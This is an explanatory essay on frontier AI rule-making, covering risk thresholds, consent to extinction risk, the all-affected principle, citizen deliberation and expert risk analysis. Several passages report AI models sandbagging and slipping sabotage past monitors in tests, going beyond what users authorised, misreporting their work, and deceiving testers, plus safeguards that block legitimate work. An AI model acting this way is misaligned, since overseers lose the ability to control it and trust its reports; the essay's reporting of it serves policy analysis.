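# Public and Stakeholder Preferences in Setting Frontier AI Rules

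## How public and stakeholder views reach frontier AI rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can draft a contract, write software and work through a chemistry problem, unlike a narrow system built for a single job such as reading X-rays. The frontier moves whenever a developer trains a stronger system, so lawmakers need a measurable threshold to regulate it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the United States Congress, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

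Legislatures, regulators and developers themselves may all write rules for frontier AI. They hear from the public, including people who never use AI but are affected by it, and from stakeholders. Stakeholders are organisations or groups with an identifiable interest in a rule, such as developers, trade unions and civil society bodies. People disagree about how much authority these views should carry, above all on how much danger a society should accept.

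### The four decisions

Whoever writes a frontier AI rule has to decide whether a developer may build a system, how much risk is acceptable, which safeguards the developer must put in place, and who checks compliance.

Whether developers need permission to build a model matters because the model can do damage before it is released. In 2026, test versions of models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' platforms online, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for certain results. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further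 and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Acceptable risk is the level of risk that a decision-maker or a population is prepared to bear for the benefits. A risk threshold turns that judgement into a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, above which a developer may not build or release the system, or must add safeguards. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the capability thresholds that AI developers mostly use. These use what a model can do, for instance in hacking, as a proxy for the risk.

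Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its actions, and restricting who may use it. The developer's own staff, an auditor hired by the developer, or a government inspector can check these safeguards. In late 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and promised them deep access to its internal models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

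### Facts and values in one release

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how factual and moral questions mix in these decisions. Two days earlier, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to grade dangerous capabilities. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model to which OpenAI had given that rating. Under the framework, the rating called for stronger safeguards during development and before release, and OpenAI released the model once it judged that those safeguards were in place.

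According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour roughly half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also better resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a model's refusals. But it was harder to monitor. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, they found that it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get sabotage past the monitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, by misidentifying it as misuse.

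Much of this is a matter of fact, even where nobody yet knows the answer, including how often an attacker will get past the safeguards, how much damage will follow, and how often the monitors will miss something outside a test. Experiments and incident records can narrow the range of answers, and later events can prove an expert wrong. But experiments can't settle questions of value, such as whether half as many flags is few enough, or whether the gain to Astra's users justifies some chance of a severe attack on people who never agreed to the risk.

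Each of the four decisions involves both facts and values. Whether further training would produce a model that its developer cannot control is a factual question, but whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control is reason enough to give up the model's benefits is a question of value. Analysts estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and someone then has to judge how much risk is acceptable. Engineers can count the attacks that a safeguard blocks and the legitimate tasks that it interrupts, but those counts don't determine how many interruptions are worth accepting to block one attack. Tests can show whether outside evaluators find faults that a company's staff miss, though a person might believe that the public is owed an independent check even if the staff were just as accurate.

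The division is imperfect because value judgements also enter the estimates. An analyst has to choose which harms to count, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that discrimination and other harms to people's rights are hard to express as numbers. An estimate built only from what is easy to measure therefore gives those harms no weight. The choice of comparison also affects the estimate. Many developers judge a new model by the risk it adds to a baseline, such as their previous model, so total risk can keep rising even though each increase looks small. Astra's halved rate of flags is this kind of comparison. The lower rate is good news about the model's conduct, but a more capable model can do more harm when it does misbehave.

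Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had trouble staying within what users had authorised, and there were also problems with how it reported its work to them. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. In all three cases OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it.

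### How rule-makers collect views

Rule-makers can consult other people in several ways, and the method they choose largely determines whose views they hear.

| Method | Who takes part | How they come to take part | What they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Members of the public, often a thousand or more | A pollster draws a sample that should resemble the population | Fixed questions, answered alone and on the spot |
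| Public consultation | Companies, trade bodies, campaign groups and motivated individuals | They respond to an open call | A published proposal, on which they comment in their own words |
| Stakeholder panel | Representatives of organised interests | The convenor invites them, or their organisations nominate them | How to write or amend a rule, often over several meetings |
| Deliberative body | Ordinary members of the public | The organisers draw lots, often adjusting for age, region and the like | A question that they have studied and discussed with one another and with experts |

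A deliberative poll is one form of the last method. Organisers survey a random sample of people, have them read balanced material and discuss the issue, then survey them again to measure any change in their views.

In 2026 the US government sought views on AI policy both through open comment and by invitation. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Anyone could comment, though few people outside the field would have known to. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to discuss regulating frontier models, according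 to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The government decided who attended. In October the administration set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the force is to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies before it reports. The government again chooses who takes part, but from a wider range of groups.

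All these methods gather stated preferences, or what people say they want when asked. Economists often put more trust in revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose when they have to give something up.

### Preferences about oneself and about others

A self-regarding preference concerns what happens to the person who holds it. For example, a freelance programmer might want looser safeguards on Astra because the interruptions cost her paid hours. An other-regarding preference concerns what happens to other people, including the risks they bear. The same programmer has one if she would accept the interruptions to stop criminals from using the model against a hospital in a country she will never visit. She can hold both preferences, and if survey researchers asked her only whether she supports the safeguards, her answer would not show which one produced it.

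Survey results on jobs show how easily expectations can be mistaken for concerns. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review by Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), reports that in May 2023, 64% of British adults expected robotics and AI to destroy more jobs than they create, while only 14% worried about their own current job. The larger figure is a forecast, so the gap between the two doesn't measure concern for other people. Whether people expect others to lose their jobs doesn't show how much they would mind if it happened.

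### What a preference can do

Knowing what people want does not settle what officials should do about it. For example, most people in a country might accept a six-month delay to every frontier release in return for a lower chance of a serious cyberattack, but officials would still have to decide whether to require the delay.

Officials might treat a public preference for a six-month delay before release as evidence that helps them predict how people will react or estimate how much people value safety. They would then owe it no more deference than any other fact. They might instead treat it as a reason in its own right, which they must weigh against the drawbacks of delay, national security and technical advice, any of which could outweigh it. The preference could also limit what officials may approve. They could choose a longer delay or add other safeguards, but they could not approve a release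 without the delay the public had demanded. Or the preference could be binding, in which case officials would have to adopt the six-month delay as the rule.

Arguments about "listening to the public" often go wrong because the parties have different roles for the public in mind. Dreksler and colleagues present information on public attitudes as an input to democratic policymaking, which is a much weaker role than a veto. In the American elections of November 2026, the public had several roles at once. Voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and where such a measure has legal force, the vote itself makes the rule. Crowell & Moring report an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure is evidence for policymakers to consider, but it does not set AI policy. Voters also elected representatives,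 who stand for many things besides AI and have to work out what their supporters want done about it.

### Who sets acceptable risk in late 2026

Frontier AI companies mostly set their own safety rules. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, picks its own capability thresholds and decides what follows when a model crosses one. Some frameworks call for stopping at that point, while others call for stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that these differences make the companies' choices hard for outsiders to follow. By contrast, Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, while the company has to prove that its product meets it.

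Public law has begun to constrain AI companies, but they still decide how much risk to accept. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Under the accompanying Code of Practice, they should apply risk acceptance criteria with a margin for error and explain why they are going ahead with a release, but the Code sets no common numerical limit.

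In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their framework for assessing catastrophic risk and, as enacted, lets them set the thresholds. No federal statute overrides such state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act was still a bill at the end of November 2026, and that Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, was rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws, although her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. As introduced, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

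The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. It is voluntary, carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor will check controls the companies designed themselves, and the accord sets no limit on acceptable risk.

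Some developers say that the decision should not be theirs alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and the company holds that society should decide how far that is, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It also leaves open what it would mean for society to decide, and on that there are four main positions:

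- Advocates of public consent hold that nobody may impose a serious risk on a population that has not agreed to bear it.
- Advocates of expert analysis would have specialists set the level of risk, using methods like those of aviation and nuclear safety.
- Advocates of informed deliberation want ordinary citizens to judge, but only after they have studied the question and argued it through.
- Advocates of negotiation would leave the terms to bargaining among the organised groups that the rule affects, since those groups know its consequences best and have to live with them.

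## The case for requiring public consent

The demand for public consent rests on a short argument:

1. Companies that develop ever more capable AI may be exposing everyone to a grave risk, up to and including death.
2. Anyone who exposes people to a grave risk without their agreement wrongs them.
3. So these companies need people's agreement before they go further.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) begins by imagining that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. You say no. Häggström compares the driver with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5, and argues that Altman had an even greater duty of restraint. Nobody could state the probability of an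 AI catastrophe, and eight billion lives were at stake rather than four. The driver had also asked his passengers, while Altman had asked few or none of the people he might endanger.

OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no such catastrophe followed, but a reckless choice can turn out well. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes an engineer who sends a very heavy load across a bridge without reinforcing it, although the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. Most people would say she acted wrongly even if the bridge held.

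### How large the risk has to be

Häggström argues that it is possible to build a machine far better than any human at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and that companies may do so fairly soon. Unless they ensure that its goals match human values, it may develop other goals and put them ahead of human welfare. He puts the current risk of extinction well into double-digit percentages, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put it at 10 to 25% in 2023. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

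The argument doesn't depend on the high estimates, since few passengers would accept the taxi driver's 1% risk either. But it does require a probability that isn't vanishingly small. Häggström would not object to a chance of 1 in 10³⁰, which he thinks is lower than the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing the street. Even at one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, though he is wary of basing a moral prohibition on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous harm.

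The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. His own is 2%, because other dangers threaten humanity anyway and AI might avert them. Someone else might accept only 0.01%, and Aaronson's willingness to take a larger risk doesn't give anyone permission to impose it on that person.

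A limit of this kind has to cover the total risk from many releases, rather than each release separately. If developers accepted a separate 2% risk of extinction with every new model, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or slightly less than half. People would therefore have to agree to the total, which no single company controls.

### The right not to be put at risk

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker notes that people endanger one another all the time, for example by driving to work or passing on the flu, and concludes that risking other people's deaths cannot be wrong in itself. Hansson agrees that a strict ban on imposing risk would make society impossible. He starts from a weaker claim, that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others, which holds unless something overrides it.

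He looks for an answer by testing possible rules. If a risk were acceptable whenever it brought a greater benefit to somebody, a factory could endanger its neighbours' health for the sake of customers who live far away. If the person at risk herself had to gain more than she stood to lose, she could stop strangers from driving through her town, since their journeys do nothing for her, and they could stop her from driving through theirs.

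Hansson resolves this deadlock through reciprocity. Each driver accepts the risk from other drivers in return for being free to drive, and all of them benefit. People can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits. One person may live beside a factory whose product she never uses, and use a product whose factory pollutes someone else's air. But such a system could still give nearly all the benefits to a protected upper class and nearly all the danger to its workers, so Hansson also requires fairness. His final rule permits a risk only if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person who bears it.

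Frontier AI does not fit that rule well. Drivers expose one another to much the same danger, but only a few companies train frontier models, and most people impose no comparable risk on them. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and then looks for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. OpenAI's executives have all three roles. A subsistence farmer without an internet connection shares the risk of extinction, has no part in the decision and has so far gained little. Under Hansson's rule, a developer would have to justify exposing her in particular, not just show that AI's total benefits exceed its total risks.

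The rule doesn't require anyone to ask her, though. A system could be fair and leave her better off without her agreement, as traffic laws do for people who never voted on them. Hansson therefore supports only part of the consent argument. He holds that each person is owed a justification, but not that only her agreement can provide one. Advocates of consent need a further reason, which may be uncertainty. Decades of accident records show roughly what people gain and lose from cars, but nobody can yet show that the farmer will benefit overall from superintelligence. When it is unclear from the evidence whether a gamble is in someone's interest, there is a good case for letting her judge.

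### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known public demand of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

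*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the early signatories. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By late July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

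The signatories make up about one person in 112,000 worldwide. Their concern crosses political and religious lines, but because they all chose to sign, the signatures don't measure how common that concern is. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had not been asking humanity whether it agreed and that the institute had. The poll it released with the Statement found majority support for waiting, but it covered only the United States.

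The Statement doesn't define strong public buy-in. It sets no percentage and doesn't say which public has to agree or who would decide whether it had. Hardin quotes Russell as saying that the Statement is not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Russell's description fits the scientific condition better than the public one, because the prohibition would remain if scientists agreed that a system was safe but the public still objected.

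The Statement would keep the prohibition in place while scientists remained divided, even if the public were enthusiastic about lifting it. In the taxi example, the passengers' consent would have been enough for the driver to jump.

### Vetoes and majorities

Any one of those passengers could refuse on behalf of the whole car, and they would lose five minutes. That arrangement would not work for eight billion people. Hansson observes that if everyone could veto the risks they bear, one neighbour could forbid another to drive, and the second could forbid the first to heat his house with coal. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". Somebody would always refuse superintelligence too, so there would be little point in asking for everyone's consent.

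In his 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström concedes that requiring every person's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, which he finds excessive. He asks instead for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population".

But it is not clear that a majority can consent for a minority. If 60% of the world accepted the risk of extinction, the other 3.2 billion people would face it without having agreed to it. Democracies do let majorities bind minorities, but usually with some protection for the losing side. It can try to reverse the decision at the next election, and a constitution may protect some of its interests from any vote. Extinction could not be reversed at a later election, and the interest at stake is survival.

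Requiring a supermajority would reduce the number of unwilling people, but a two-thirds rule could still leave about 2.7 billion and a 90% rule 800 million. Nothing in the argument favours either threshold. Raising the threshold also lets a smaller minority block superintelligence. Under a 90% rule, a little over a tenth of humanity could deny everyone else the medicines it might produce.

Majority rule can be defended, but doing so changes the argument. In 2025 Häggström wrote that informed consent as medicine understands it doesn't suit engineering projects that affect a whole society, and called instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent". A fair vote can give a government the authority to act over the objections of the losing side, but it doesn't turn their refusal into agreement. On this view, putting people in grave danger wrongs them if they aren't given a fair say.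 That claim is weaker than the one in the opening argument and easier to defend, since many people already accept it about going to war. Häggström doesn't keep the two kinds of consent apart, since in his 2026 essay he describes the earlier paper as insisting on informed consent.

He wanted collective consent to come through elections centred on AI risk, with a well-informed electorate, and said in 2025 that neither existed. By November 2026 AI mattered to many American voters, but the ballot measures they approved restricted data centres. Those votes are weak evidence of how much risk of extinction the voters would accept.

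### People in other countries

Even an ideal American election would leave out more than nine-tenths of the people at risk. Political theorists call the question of who belongs to "the people" the boundary problem. According to *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, one common answer is that "the people" includes everyone the decision affects.

The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, explains why countries have used geography instead to decide who gets a say. Neighbours usually deal with one another often, on many matters and with important results, so it makes sense for them to make rules together. In Japan just before the American navy arrived in the 1850s, nearly everything the rulers did affected only people in Japan, so an electorate of everyone there would have matched the people affected. But living nearby was always a rough guide to whom a decision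 would affect, and globalisation has made it a poor one. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whom a state's policy significantly affects should have a say in it, wherever they live. If the United States permits a training run that could end in catastrophe, a bus driver in Lagos has as much at stake as a voter in Ohio.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's expansive reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but argues that on this reading the principle can no longer serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries around democratic units, because it gives nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. This is a serious problem when deciding who should have a say over farm subsidies. It matters less for extinction, which would affect everyone, but it matters again for smaller harms, such as a cyberattack that might close hospitals in one country and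 go unnoticed in the next.

*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes a different objection, that arguments from the principle to global democracy don't specify what is wrong with being affected. A new bakery affects the old one across the street, but the old baker has no right to vote on whether it opens. This objection is weaker against the consent argument because that argument identifies a wrong, which is exposing someone to grave danger.

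If people get a say because their interests are at stake, those with more at stake might deserve a bigger say. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses a rule that weights each vote by how much the decision affects the voter. A healthy 20-year-old would lose more years of life to an AI catastrophe than an 85-year-old, while a patient with an incurable disease might lose the most from a delay in AI development. Under this rule, voters would have to agree on how to measure these stakes before they could vote on anything else.

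Angell and Huseby also consider a scheme, proposed by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, that gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they wish. This avoids the need for an official measure of stakes. But someone short of food might use all her votes on food policy and none on AI, even though an AI catastrophe would kill her too.

Goodin notes that the principle covers only who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote. Whether AI risk is such a matter needs a separate argument. No existing institution could hold a worldwide vote, and many governments would not let their citizens vote freely in one. Even voluntary online votes have struggled. Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies, but the experiment failed because turnout was low (Frazier, 2026, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*).

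Frazier proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a developer trains its model to follow. Developers would have to adopt one of them to qualify for federal contracts. This would give ordinary people some power over how models behave. But a developer could forgo the contracts, and the council would not decide whether anyone should build a more dangerous model. The council would also have no foreign members.

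### A worldwide sample

If a global vote isn't possible, researchers can still consult a sample of the world's population. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes the largest such effort on AI so far, a series called Global Dialogues. In 2025 the project ran six rounds with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. Participants weigh trade-offs and respond to one another's ideas, and AI tools help translate and run the discussion. The project calls this "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI.

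The Collective Intelligence Project is more careful in its account of Round 9, which it describes as a structured dialogue and not a nationally representative poll. The round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them had reliable internet access, they were disproportionately urban, and 67% were under 35. There were on average 16 participants per country, too few to show what people in any one country think. Hansson's rule gives particular weight to people who bear a risk and gain little from it, and many of those people have no internet connection.

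Round 9 asked about AI's role in democracy, so it can't show whether people accept the risk of catastrophe. One result is relevant to the all-affected principle. When participants explained why AI should not make certain decisions, at least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. But participants were comparing people with machines, and they may not want foreigners to vote on the laws of the participants' own countries.

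The answers may also be unstable. The project's review of 2025 reported that 58% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. In Round 9, 36.6% agreed with a similar statement. Differences in wording or in the sample may explain the gap, but a shift that large would be enough to reverse a solid majority.

The Collective Intelligence Project wants governments and AI companies, by 2027, to build its results into decisions about releasing models. It lists the Future of Life Institute among its funders and OpenAI and Anthropic among its partners, so it has ties to both campaigners for a prohibition and the companies they want to restrain. If its plan succeeded, officials and developers would have a regular source of information on worldwide opinion, but they would still decide how much weight to give it.

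### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent future generations from ever existing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated, on fairly conservative assumptions, that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth.

Nobody can ask future generations for their consent, and it isn't clear that the idea of their consent makes sense. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that the debate over whether future generations consent, or would consent, to heritable genetic changes is confused, and that informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict such changes.

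Extinction makes the confusion worse. If AI kills everyone, the future people who might have refused consent will never exist, so nobody will have ignored their refusal. If AI goes well, they will exist and have little reason to complain. Someone can still think it terrible to prevent so many lives, but that is a claim about the value of those lives, not about consent. Häggström has some sympathy for that claim but now regards it as an impractical detour, given that AI threatens people who are already alive.

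Other harms could reach people who will exist. A child born in 2040 may grow up under a government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove. A legislature could appoint a guardian to speak for such people, or a citizens' assembly could reserve seats for members who vote on their behalf. Either would ensure that someone raised their interests. But people in 2100 would want both freedom and the medicines that AI might discover, and a proxy would have to guess how they would trade one against the other. They could never dismiss a proxy who guessed wrong. The number of votes a proxy should have is also unclear. If proxies had one vote for each of 10¹⁶ potential people, they would outvote everyone now alive by more than a million to one.

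### Could a poll count as informed consent?

The standard of informed consent comes from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, it replaced trust in the doctor's judgement during the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential". A doctor now has to explain a procedure and its risks, check that the patient understands, and accept a refusal.

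No ordinary poll meets that standard. A person who tells a pollster that she somewhat supports AI development is giving an opinion without meaning to authorise anything, and if she says no, the developer can carry on. If a hospital found that 70% of its patients favoured an operation, it still could not perform it on the other 30%, or on patients it had never asked. A perfectly representative sample of the world's population would have the same defect, because it could only estimate how many people would agree.

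Respondents would also have to know what they were agreeing to, and developers can't fully tell them. OpenAI said in its technical report on GPT-4 that the model probably couldn't yet replicate itself and gather resources on its own, but that the risks needed further research. Häggström compares this with the Manhattan Project's report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, in which the physicists judged this very unlikely but also recommended more work. People can consent despite uncertainty, as patients do when they volunteer for the first trials of new drugs. But those patients are told how little their doctors know, and a pollster's two-sentence introduction can't convey how little developers know about AI.

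A yes-or-no question also leaves out alternatives. Many of the Statement's signatories want AI tools for medicine and science without superintelligence, but they could not say so in a yes-or-no poll on whether to go ahead.

A referendum after a long campaign would come closer to consent, since voters would have time to learn and would know that their votes counted. It would still bind the people who voted no. Using a chatbot isn't consent either, because a person who refuses to use one faces the same risk of extinction as everyone else.

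Polls are better evidence that the public has not consented than that it has. If well-designed polls repeatedly found that most people had not accepted the risks of frontier AI, it would be hard for a company to maintain that the public had tacitly done so.

### The risks of waiting

People will also die during any delay in building superintelligence. Bostrom, as Häggström quotes him, notes that disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people a day, many of whom superintelligence might save. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and his model of the life expectancy of people now alive mostly favours an early launch. The people who would die during a pause haven't agreed to it, so if a healthy person may veto the launch, a cancer patient could claim a veto over the delay. Hansson concedes that actual consent gives little guidance when every option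 carries risk and everyone claims the right to avoid risks that others impose.

One reply is that causing a danger differs from failing to remove one. Hansson's right protects people from risks that arise through the actions of others, and supporters of a pause didn't cause the patient's cancer. This reply works for a company that chooses to wait, but less well for a government that makes every company wait, because a law that blocks a cure is also an action. A health minister who banned a promising drug could not excuse the ban by saying that the disease caused the deaths.

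Häggström criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent. The omission is striking because Bostrom's argument relies on an analogy to surgery, and a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even to save her life. Bostrom's defenders could answer that people can't each choose for themselves, because the whole world has to undergo this operation or go without it. That is true, but it supports making the decision collectively rather than leaving it to the surgeon.

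Häggström also doubts that people want the gamble. He suspects that the average person would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many people also care about future generations, whom Bostrom's analysis leaves out. Launching anyway, on the ground that people misunderstand their own interests, would be a kind of paternalism that Häggström rejects. He offers no survey evidence for his guess about the average person, and people who are already dying might well answer differently.

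About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. A one-percentage-point risk of extinction, in a world of eight billion people, equals 80 million expected deaths. So even if superintelligence could prevent every death from the day of its launch, delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by a full percentage point. If the delay lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point, it would lose far more lives than it saved. This count treats the death of a child and the death of a 90-year-old as equal losses, and nobody knows how much safer a year of waiting would make the launch.

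Supporters of a halt admit that it has drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, accepts that a halt would mean giving up useful AI and would create some openings for authoritarian rule, but argues that the present course creates more of these openings.

If going ahead and waiting both endanger people who haven't agreed to the risk, a fair vote would have to offer the public both options and describe the likely deaths from each. Waiting could no longer be treated as a safe option that needs no permission. Some rule would still have to apply until the vote, and Häggström would require developers to show that a model's risk is small before they release it. He doesn't think current safety tests can show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation that will arise once people are using a model, and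 a model that can deceive its testers may pass them all.

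## The case for setting risk levels by expert analysis

A rule requiring a model's risk to be small needs a figure for "small". Advocates of expert analysis want officials to calculate that figure rather than ask the public for it. Aviation regulators don't poll passengers on how often an engine may fail, and few passengers would want them to. Advocates argue that people judge rare harms badly and that risks should be measured consistently. A safety team that spends a month on one danger can't spend it on another, and nobody can tell which choice protects more people without estimating both dangers in the same units.

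### Errors in public judgement

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, published in 1978, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested how well Americans could judge the frequency of different causes of death. More participants picked tornadoes than asthma as the more common cause, although asthma killed about 20 times as many people. News coverage probably explains part of this. Slovic and Barbara Combs studied two American newspapers and found about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases combined, although diseases killed about 100 times as many people. People who judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind will overestimate heavily reported dangers. They may also underestimate a catastrophe that has never happened, so the public could just as easily be too relaxed about frontier AI as too frightened.

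The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a different error in his 2002 article *Probability Neglect*. When an outcome stirs strong feelings, people focus on how bad it would be and barely notice how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18. A risk threshold for frontier AI is partly a probability, so someone who gives nearly the same answer for 1% and 99% can't say where to set it.

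Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle* that public alarm, hasty legislation and cautious technical guesswork reinforce one another. In one of his examples, a waste dump in New Hampshire had mostly been cleaned up when the government pressed the last company to burn the remaining soil, at a cost of $9.3 million. Everyone agreed that a child could already eat small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. Burning it would have raised that to 245 days, but no children played there because the site was a swamp. Breyer proposed a small, prestigious group of career officials, protected from political pressure, who would compare risks across government and direct money where it would save the most lives.

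Breyer's example of the dump also counts against experts. The government had plenty of them, and he blames both frightened voters and officials who pursue a single goal to the last detail. The example supports comparing risks more than it supports deferring to the specialists in charge of any one risk.

### From a yearly limit to a single release

Comparing the risks of frontier AI in this way requires a risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides the task of setting one into two parts. Officials first decide which harms the threshold covers, over what period, in which places, and how directly a model has to cause them. They then decide how much of that risk to allow, which requires them to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should matter, and judge whether it is worse to block a safe model or to release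 a dangerous one.

Many regulators limit a person's risk of death from a hazard to one in a million a year. Suppose a regulator applied that limit to frontier AI worldwide. The other figures in this example are invented.

1. Eight billion people who each face a one-in-a-million risk add up to 8,000 expected deaths a year.
2. The regulator assigns a quarter of these, 2,000, to biological attacks and the rest to other dangers.
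3. Developers release ten frontier models a year and each stays in use for two years, so 20 models share the allowance. Each one gets 100 expected deaths a year.
4. Analysts expect a successful attack to kill a million people on average. One release may therefore raise the yearly probability of an attack by 100 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000.

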